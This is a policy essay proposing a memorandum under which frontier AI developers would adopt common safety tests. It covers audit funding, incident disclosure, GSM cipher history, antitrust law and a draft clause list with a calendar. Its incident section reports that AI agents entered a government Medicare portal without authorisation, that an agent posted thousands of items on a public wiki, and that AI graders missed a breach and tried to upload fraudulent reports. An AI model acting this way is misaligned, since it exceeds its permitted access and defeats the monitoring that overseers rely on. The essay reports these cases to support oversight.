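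Audited companies usually pay their auditors, an arrangement with a bad history in finance. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. An auditor of frontier AI could hardly avoid this dependence, because there are only about three leading developers. At AAL-3, the proposal requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Signatories could pay into a common fund whose managers chose the auditors, so no developer could dismiss a strict auditor. The money would still come from the industry, which is one reason the proposal calls for a public authority to approve the standards that auditors must meet.

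### How late outsiders learned of incidents in 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some idea of how much outsiders learn without audits. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German software developers' wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

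Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks about thousands of strange posts on a wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had signed a European code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the posts did not clearly count as either. A memorandum that listed only the incidents its drafters could imagine would leave similar gaps.

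OpenAI released six more cases on 16 September and began a new internal process for reporting safety issues, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. By 16 October it had published 19. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model grading its work did not consistently flag this and marked some of the answers correct. In the most recent case, from 6 October, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. A standard that relied on AI graders to check compliance would therefore need people to check the graders.

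The best-documented case is the breach of the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent retrieved public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
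|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |

OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days before it wrote to the agency. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. A reporting deadline would achieve little unless developers also had to monitor their agents, because even an honest developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluation runs and all training in which models learn from rewards, which should help it notice breaches sooner.

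OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). With those findings, the agency could have closed the hole in its server without knowing why the agent had attacked it. The Australian side was slow too, partly because the email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public. A named contact in each government would be an easy remedy.

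The agent was an internal model without the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI could have kept a promise to test models before public release without testing this one.

The 19 cases don't show that OpenAI's models behave worse than its competitors', since a company that looks harder and publishes more will appear worse. These cases may also be a small part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in late September. Many of those may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell how many.

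### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Details of how they train a model are valuable to competitors, and thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Publishing how a safeguard works can help someone get around it. Developers also withhold their analysis of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because that analysis could help an attacker.

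These are better reasons for refusing to publish than for refusing to admit an auditor. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential acquirers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Some risk would remain, because an auditor could still leak secrets, deliberately or by accident.

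Test questions need a different kind of secrecy, because testers have to hide them from the developer as well as the public to keep them out of training data. But an outside tester normally has to send each question to the developer's computers, where the company could keep a copy and later train on it, perhaps by mistake. The memorandum could forbid signatories from keeping the questions, although only a fairly deep audit could confirm that they had complied.

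None of these reasons obviously explains OpenAI's silence about the wiki, since its agents had written their posts on a public website.

### GSM's secret ciphers

GSM also had a secret part, the cipher that scrambles the radio signal between a phone and the network so that nobody nearby can listen to the call. The published specifications described how phones should use the cipher but left out the cipher itself, which the signatories' organisation gave to operators under a confidentiality agreement.

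ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) describes how a closed group of experts produced A5/2 between November 1992 and March 1993. By then, operators outside Europe wanted to use GSM, but export rules restricted which countries could receive the original cipher, A5/1.

The process for designing and evaluating the A5/2 cipher looked careful. Two organisations designed it and five others evaluated it, and more of the budget went to evaluation than to design. The evaluators ran 18 statistical tests. When the cipher failed another organisation's test, the designers changed a parameter, and the cipher then passed. The evaluators found no weakness that would make eavesdropping practical, and ETSI kept their full report secret.

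In 1999 an outsider reverse-engineered the cipher from a phone. In the same month, other researchers showed that A5/2 was so weak that cheap equipment could probably break it during a call. Secrecy had kept independent experts from discovering this weakness for six years, but it did not stop a determined person from obtaining the design.

Even if the evaluators were skilled enough to see the problem, they may not have been free to fix it. The signatories' organisation, which wrote the requirements, wanted a cipher that several countries' export controls would permit. Members of the expert group also had to get approval from their national authorities before releasing the cipher, and a much stronger design might not have been approved.

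GSM engineers describe similar pressure over the original cipher. In The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014), Haug recalled a British delegate telling him that the British secret services wanted weaker security so that they could eavesdrop more easily. The engineers had wanted a 128-bit key (the secret number that unlocks a call), and the British proposed 48 bits. In Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*, the Norwegian engineer Jan Arild Audestad describes the compromise as a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero.

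Each bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so fixing ten bits cut the search by a factor of 1,024. Anyone who knew only that GSM used a 64-bit key would have overestimated how strong the encryption was.

These recollections date from more than 20 years later, but they fit other evidence. Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot, in *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security*, also conclude that GSM was deliberately weakened under political pressure, and they call GSM the weakest link in later mobile networks. CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* reports that researchers in Bochum studied another secret cipher, which protected data sent over GSM networks, and thought its weakness was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

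This suggests that adding evaluators does not make a closed group reliable if they all answer to bodies with an interest in the result. A committee of developers' employees could have the same problem when designing a safety test, since all their employers would prefer one that did not delay releases. Outsiders who never saw the test would find it hard to object.

Cryptographers usually deal with this by publishing the cipher and keeping only the key secret. GSM moved in that direction with a later cipher, A5/3, and ETSI (2012) published a detailed report on its design and evaluation. In an AI safety test, the questions could be treated like the key. Testers would keep them secret but publish the method and their evidence that the test detects what it should. When they retired a set of questions, they could publish the harmless ones and show the dangerous ones to experts whom the developers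 had not chosen.

Publishing the method would weaken the test, whereas a good cipher stays secure when its method is published. A developer that knows how a test works, even one that never sees the questions, can train its model to do well on it without making the model safer.

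## What AI and competition law require, allow and forbid

Most of the operators in 1987 belonged to a government, and all of them needed radio frequencies, some of which a Community directive had reserved for GSM. A developer in California, by contrast, can release a frontier model without a licence, but it already has legal duties on safety, and more begin in January 2027. None of these laws specifies the tests a developer must run, so a memorandum could still do that. Competition law limits what else the memorandum could contain, because its signatories would be rivals, unlike most of the 1987 operators.

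### State laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Each developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, but must follow the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

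A memorandum could use this penalty. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wrote the common test into its framework, a company that skipped the test would break Californian law. But a developer could later remove the test, because it may revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also very small for a company that expects to gain several weeks' lead on its competitors.

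New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but without a common test, auditors at two companies would be checking different things.

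The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a common test. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not list any, and few yet exist for frontier safety. A test that the leading developers had agreed on would be an obvious candidate, and a developer that used it could argue it had met this requirement.

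These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, but it must still obey the Act. The code lists risks that signatories must assess, including biological weapons and loss of control, but lets them choose the test questions and decide which scores count as dangerous.

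| Law | Starts | Main safety duties | Are particular tests prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar, plus an annual independent audit | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce risks, report incidents | No, but evaluations must use standardised methods |

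### A fixed date without a finished standard

The AI Act also set a date for its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, before anyone had written the technical standards. The Act sets general requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and the standards were supposed to turn these into things an engineer could check.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. Most of the standards were still unfinished in November 2025, nine months before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The Commission then proposed starting the duties some months after the standards were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest for most systems. Parliament and the member governments preferred a fixed date and settled on December 2027, a delay of 16 months.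 For systems built into regulated products, the duties begin in August 2028.

GSM operators lost income while they waited for the phone tests, but many companies covered by the AI Act gained time from the delay. In July 2025, dozens of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. AI developers waiting for a common safety test would similarly gain time from a delay, so their memorandum would need a fallback like the interim GSM test.

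### Voluntary testing and the talks with China

The American government tests frontier models but has no general power to require such testing. Its testing centre CAISI, part of NIST, examines models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under agreements with their developers. It also helps write guidance on testing. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that a 2026 executive order on AI security also depends on developers volunteering their models for testing before release, and that there are doubts about what companies would get in return.

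Chinese developers would be outside both an American memorandum and most of these laws, unless they sell in the places concerned. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) adds that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Neither meeting produced a common test or a date for one. The incident channel might be useful sooner, since OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

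### Why the Commission cleared the ECR 900 consortium

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids companies to agree on things they ought to compete over. The main EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which was Article 85 of an earlier treaty when GSM suppliers had to comply with it.

In December 1987 AEG, Alcatel and Nokia formed a consortium called ECR 900 to develop, make and sell GSM network equipment. While the agreement lasted, none of them was allowed to bid alone for a GSM network in Europe. The European Commission still found that the agreement did not restrict competition, because none of the three could realistically have bid alone.

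Its first reason was the timetable. The operators' invitations to tender, published in January 1988, required a pilot system for Denmark by the end of October 1988 and a fully tested development system for Britain by June 1989. The second was the development cost, which the companies put at 300 to 500 million Deutschmarks, nearly all of which they had to find by 1990. There were also too few qualified engineers, and there was no time to train more. Finally, there were only 15 possible customers, so a supplier might spend all that money and win no contracts.

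So the 1991 deadline persuaded suppliers to invest and also helped to make their cooperation lawful. AI developers would find this argument harder to use because they would be setting their own timetable, whereas the operators had set the one for ECR 900. Rivals can't justify working together with a deadline they chose themselves. Google could also afford to build a safety test alone. The developers could fairly say that no company can make its results comparable with its competitors' by itself, but that justifies little more than agreeing on a test method.

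ECR 900 also had rival bidders, among which the Commission listed various combinations of Ericsson, Siemens, Philips, Motorola and Orbitel. By contrast, if the three leading AI developers cooperated, their customers would have no alternative of the same quality.

The Commission accepted a clause that could be useful in an AI memorandum. Under it, a member expelled for breaking the agreement lost the right to use the technical documents the others had given it. The Commission reasoned that a company that had not done its share should not profit from the others' work. By analogy, signatories could probably deny test materials they had paid for jointly to a developer that faked its safety tests. This penalty would be mild, since a developer that wants to skip the tests may not miss the materials.

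The three companies notified the Commission of their agreement in April 1988. The Commission published a summary and invited comments from outsiders, but received none. It cleared the agreement in July 1990, almost 28 months after the notification, and the companies could not wait that long to start work.

### The carmakers' agreement on diesel emissions

The Commission took a very different view of technical cooperation among German carmakers. According to Leigh Day, a law firm that acts for claimants, the companies met regularly from 2009 to 2014 to discuss a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting urea, sold as AdBlue. The companies had the technology to clean the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so.

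In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reports that Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their involvement. PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion* notes that this was the first time the Commission had fined companies for holding back a technical development rather than for a more familiar practice such as price fixing.

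The Commission fined the companies for agreeing to do no better than a common minimum. According to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, it left open whether their cars met the legal limits, so the fines did not depend on a breach of emissions law.

Because the case was new, the Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation it accepted. They could standardise the filler neck, the opening through which drivers add AdBlue. They could also discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop a shared software platform for dosing it. An AI test format resembles the filler neck, since it lets different companies' products fit the same equipment and leaves each company free to make a better product. But an agreement that nobody would test for more than the listed dangers, or advertise that its model was safer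 than the others, would look much like the carmakers' agreement. The law firm Ashurst similarly writes in *The car emission cleaning cartel* that environmental agreements can be lawful if they help competition but must not be a cover for a cartel.

This danger is easy to overlook because it could arise without bad intent. Suppose the common biology test takes three weeks and one developer usually spends six. Its managers might ask why they should spend three more weeks than the industry thinks necessary. They would break no competition law by deciding alone to cut back, but the signatories might break it if they discussed the change and all settled on three weeks. The memorandum should therefore state that its tests are a minimum and that each signatory may do more and publish the results.

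The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors create a further difficulty. They treat a standard as normally harmless to competition if anyone may take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can get access on fair terms, and nobody is obliged to comply. A testing memorandum could meet every condition except the last, because its purpose is to oblige the signatories to use the test. That does not make it unlawful, but the developers would have to justify the obligation itself.

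### How American courts treat standards and joint delays

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without hearing the companies' reasons.

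*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this distinction to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to stop, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

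The measures that make a promise reliable therefore also increase the legal risk. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, developers would keep a promise to run slow tests only if breaking it carried a penalty. A penalty for releasing a model too early is harder to defend than one for publishing results in the wrong format.

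Safety may not be a sufficient legal defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on third parties. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation.

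Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month each, and a court finds that an agreed delay made the service worth 10% less for two months. The subscribers would have lost $40 million, so the companies would owe them $120 million.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay on pacing. They do not object to any company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Public replies to an essay are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed memorandum that delayed releases would give future plaintiffs much stronger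 evidence.

American law is more lenient toward joint research and standards bodies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Members who notify the government in time can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Developing a test together could qualify. But the Act mostly excludes agreements about how members market or distribute their own products, so it would not protect a promise to hold back a model.

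Since 2004 the Act has also covered standards bodies that are open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. It protects the body but not the companies that take part in its work. To qualify, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have to admit members other than its founders. They have modelled it on FINRA, but FINRA's legal position is a poor guide to theirs because a federal agency oversees FINRA under a statute.

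Courts have good reason to worry about who writes a safety standard. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The steel makers argued that plastic was a fire hazard. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic conduit hold them liable. Three AI companies that keep their models on their own computers could similarly shut out competitors whose models people can download, for example by agreeing on a test that fails any model its developer cannot withdraw. That rule may have a real safety reason, but outsiders would trust it more if the three companies had not written it alone.

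### Guidance, reviews and state approval

The U.S. Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They are working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

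A group of companies can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance or review letters. One thought a standards organisation might deal with the safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

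A review letter covers only what the companies described, and subscribers or state attorneys general can still sue. Even so, requesting one before signing would be sensible, especially if the developers asked about a test format rather than a pause. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

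Legal uncertainty may already be reducing joint testing. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that antitrust concerns may constrain work on unreleased models. It also quotes Anthropic as wanting more clarity about whether developers may cooperate on safety standards. But the companies had commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from each other, so it is hard to know how much the law mattered.

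A promise from the White House would not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that a price-fixing scheme did not become legal because officials knew of it or even quietly approved of it. Trump's request for regular meetings on standards under his safety accord therefore gives those meetings no special protection.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that an American state can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety despite federal antitrust law. The state must clearly adopt the policy and then actively supervise what the companies do. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board because the state had not actively supervised it. Most of the board's members were practising dentists, and it had told non-dentists who charged less to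 stop whitening teeth. A state testing board run by AI developers would also need active state supervision to be protected. State approval would not bind the European Commission, and all three leading developers sell in Europe.

### The proposed exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies or at least grant a "narrow waiver" for them. According to Huamani, Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right, since Altman was talking about starting safety work and Amodei was also proposing limits on progress.

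Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a bill for such an exemption in the U.S. Senate in July, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and help each other with testing. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go. The risks covered include weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, disruption of critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human oversight.

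Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their "exclusive purpose", with only an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. That could be hard to prove if the memorandum also offered signatories a certificate to show customers, since a plaintiff would say the certificate was meant to win business. The part about sharing information also excludes boycotts and exchanges of price information.

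The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret. That would protect details of dangerous abilities, but customers and smaller developers could not object, as outsiders could when the Commission published its summary of ECR 900. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall risk, which might include a pause that let a less careful developer take the lead.

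An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. Unlike the Senate bill, it did not expressly cover agreements to delay. It also would have removed the protection whenever either antitrust agency decided the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. It would have been less reliable for developers but also harder to abuse.

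Supporters stress security more than common tests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that American companies are failing to work together against Chinese developers that train their own models on American models' answers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries more broadly that fear of antitrust law may deter even joint safety testing that is plainly beneficial. He does not want a general exemption, however, and thinks the cleanest way to handle a pause would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

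*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own way to structure safety talks. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A developer that made its signature conditional on an exemption could wait a long time.

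The agencies have not ruled out cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The remark is close to an invitation to request a review letter.

### Which clauses would be lawful

The table sorts possible clauses by how they would probably fare under American and European law without government authorisation. No court has ruled on an AI testing agreement, so the middle rows are the least certain.

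| Clause | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for tests and reports, open to every developer | Safe | Comparable to the carmakers' filler neck |
| Freedom to run more tests and publish better results | Safe | Keeps companies competing on safety |
| A joint request for a law on testing | Safe | American law protects petitions to government, and Europe allows lobbying |
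| Joint development of test questions | Probably safe | Each developer can still write its own |
| Loss of shared test materials for a signatory that cheats | Probably safe | The Commission accepted a similar clause in ECR 900 |
| A duty to use the common test from a fixed date | Probably lawful | Serves comparability, but goes beyond a voluntary standard |
| A duty to finish the tests before release | Doubtful | Delays products, though each developer sets its own pace |
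| A promise by large customers to buy only tested models | Doubtful | Could count as a boycott |
| Rivals' access to each other's unreleased results | Doubtful | Reveals abilities and launch plans |
| A fixed waiting period or a joint pause | Probably unlawful in the United States | Limits output |
| A ceiling on testing or safeguards | Unlawful | The carmakers' offence |

The wording of a clause could move it up or down the table. A developer that agrees to "finish these tests before release" can hire more testers and launch sooner, but one that agrees to "wait three weeks before release" can't, even if the tests normally take three weeks. The first wording is easier to defend and rewards faster testing, though it also rewards careless testing unless somebody checks the work.

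An outside testing company could reduce the risk from sharing results. Each developer would send its unreleased model or its results to that company rather than to its rivals, and the company would publish the scores only after launch. Developers would then learn about each other's plans no earlier than their customers did.

The legal risk in the customers' promise is awkward because that promise is the closest AI equivalent to what the operators signed in 1987. A group of banks could lower the risk by agreeing on what test results to ask for and leaving each bank to decide what to buy, but suppliers would then have a weaker guarantee of demand than Ericsson and Nokia had. Government purchasing rules would avoid the risk, since a government can set conditions for what it buys without agreeing them with other customers.

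## A draft memorandum for AI developers, with a 38-week calendar

No company has proposed this draft, and its dates and sums are only examples. It could fit into the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. According to Stan, the body would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors, but the companies have not explained how it would enforce anything. Ericsson's historians note that the GSM memorandum became the charter of the operators' trade association, and a testing memorandum could likewise become the charter of this body.

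### Who signs and what they promise

Only developers would sign the main document. The natural candidates are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which all signed the White House accord. The main alternative is a single document for developers, large customers and governments. A 1997 agreement on satellite phones worked this way. ITU's *MoU & Arrangements* lists governments, network operators, phone makers and service providers among the signatories. The agreement's six articles covered matters such as type approval and customs, and none was legally binding.

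But customers that jointly promised to buy only tested models might face a boycott claim. Governments would therefore sign a separate page promising to ask for the common test results when they buy AI models, and each large customer could decide on its own to do the same. The main document would not depend on that page, because the American government may not want to sign anything yet. The White House told the three leading companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

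The developers would promise to run a short set of common tests and publish the results in a common format. They would not promise to hold back a model that fails, because Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should have the power to block a release and are unlikely to settle this in 38 weeks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the laws the two companies proposed in June 2026. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests, whereas the government tester in OpenAI's could not stop one. Under the memorandum, each company would still decide what to do with a dangerous model under its own safety framework.

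The shared tests would be automated and take about a week to finish. Examples are biology questions, hacking tasks and simulated situations that show how a model behaves. The memorandum would exclude slow studies of how much a model helps real people, because a promise to run them would need a heavy penalty.

### How many signatures, and what a breach costs

The memorandum would take effect once three of the five developers had signed, including at least two of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A week of testing should not lose signatories much business to developers that haven't signed. Requiring four signatures would protect them better, but if Meta stayed out, all four other developers would have to sign. Meta may stay out, since 李 reports that its chief executive publicly opposed an earlier plan for a joint public-private regulator.

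If each developer independently had a 90% chance of signing, a threshold of four would be met 92% of the time, but only 66% of the time if Meta had already refused. The lower threshold would be met 97% of the time, or 95% without Meta.

The GSM memorandum had no penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for its accord. A developer with a bad test result has more reason to cheat than a GSM operator had, so each signatory would pay a $50 million deposit and lose it if it hid or faked a result.

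The right size for the deposit depends on what a bad result costs the developer and how often auditors catch cheats. If hiding the result saves $30 million in sales and auditors catch 71% of cheats, as in the earlier audit example, the deposit has to exceed about $42 million (30 ÷ 0.71). If hiding the result saved $100 million, it would have to exceed about $141 million. A fine for releasing a model too early would protect the public more directly, but it would be harder to defend in an American court.

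### The clauses

1. From 27 March 2028, each signatory runs the common tests on every new frontier model it releases and publishes the results on the day of release. If it has not finished a test by then, it says so and publishes the result within 30 days. A developer that lets people download a model finishes the tests first. Any signatory may do more tests than these and advertise the fact.
2. The memorandum takes effect when three of the five named developers have signed, including at least two of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A signatory that wants to leave gives six months' notice.
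3. When signatories disagree about a test, they use the version with the most support as a working assumption. They replace it only with a test that is at least as good on every agreed criterion and clearly better on one. If the full version of a test is late, the provisional version applies until 25 September 2028. Signatories then repeat the test on their current models within 30 days of getting the full version.
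4. The standards body replaces the questions every March and September, and runs the old and new questions on the same models. The procedure stays the same until March 2030.
5. Any developer may join later on the same terms. It publishes results for its newest model within 90 days and pays a share of future costs but not of past ones. It can change an earlier choice only by offering a better test.
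6. Each signatory pays a $50 million deposit and writes these promises into its published safety framework. If an auditor finds that it hid or faked a result, it loses the deposit, and it loses access to the shared test materials until it publishes a correct result. Signing gives no protection against lawsuits.

The working-assumption clause copies the compromise at Madeira. Suppose two developers want models to have one attempt at each question and a third wants five. The engineers would adopt one attempt and carry on, and the third developer would not have to say that it agreed. It could still get the rule changed later by showing that five attempts measure danger better.

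Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Replacing the test questions twice a year is a compromise, because writing new ones for every model would be most adaptable but would make it impossible to compare two models released a month apart.

The rule for late joiners may matter more than it seems, because GSM grew from 15 signatories to more than 700 operators in twenty years, by the GSMA's count. Charging late joiners extra could discourage waiting, but competition authorities favour standards that are open on fair terms, and early signatories already have an advantage because they choose the first tests. The standards body should also publish everything except the test questions. Smaller AI companies were unhappy in August 2026 when the American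 government kept the rules of a voluntary framework private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

The standards body, not the developer, would assign each auditor. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) reports that Anthropic has proposed a similar system for a future law, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The sentence about lawsuits also follows Anthropic's position. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Keeping a voluntary promise is an even weaker reason to grant that protection.

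### The calendar

The first four dates keep the intervals of 1987, counted from Monday 4 January 2027.

| Date | Week | Step | Counterpart in GSM | Groundwork in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | 0 | Testers start comparing rival methods on the same models | Paris trials | Mostly done |
| 8 March | 9 | Engineers make provisional choices | Madeira meeting | Done for the report format, partly done for biology and hacking tests |
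| 7 June | 22 | Chief executives settle what the engineers could not | Bonn declaration | Partly done |
| 27 September | 38 | Developers sign | Copenhagen | Little done |
| 3 January 2028 | 52 | Developers have contracts with outside testers | Contracts of autumn 1988 | A full supply of certified auditors would take years |
| 27 March 2028 | 64 | Common tests apply | Planned opening in July 1991 | Reliable tests for loss of control would take years |

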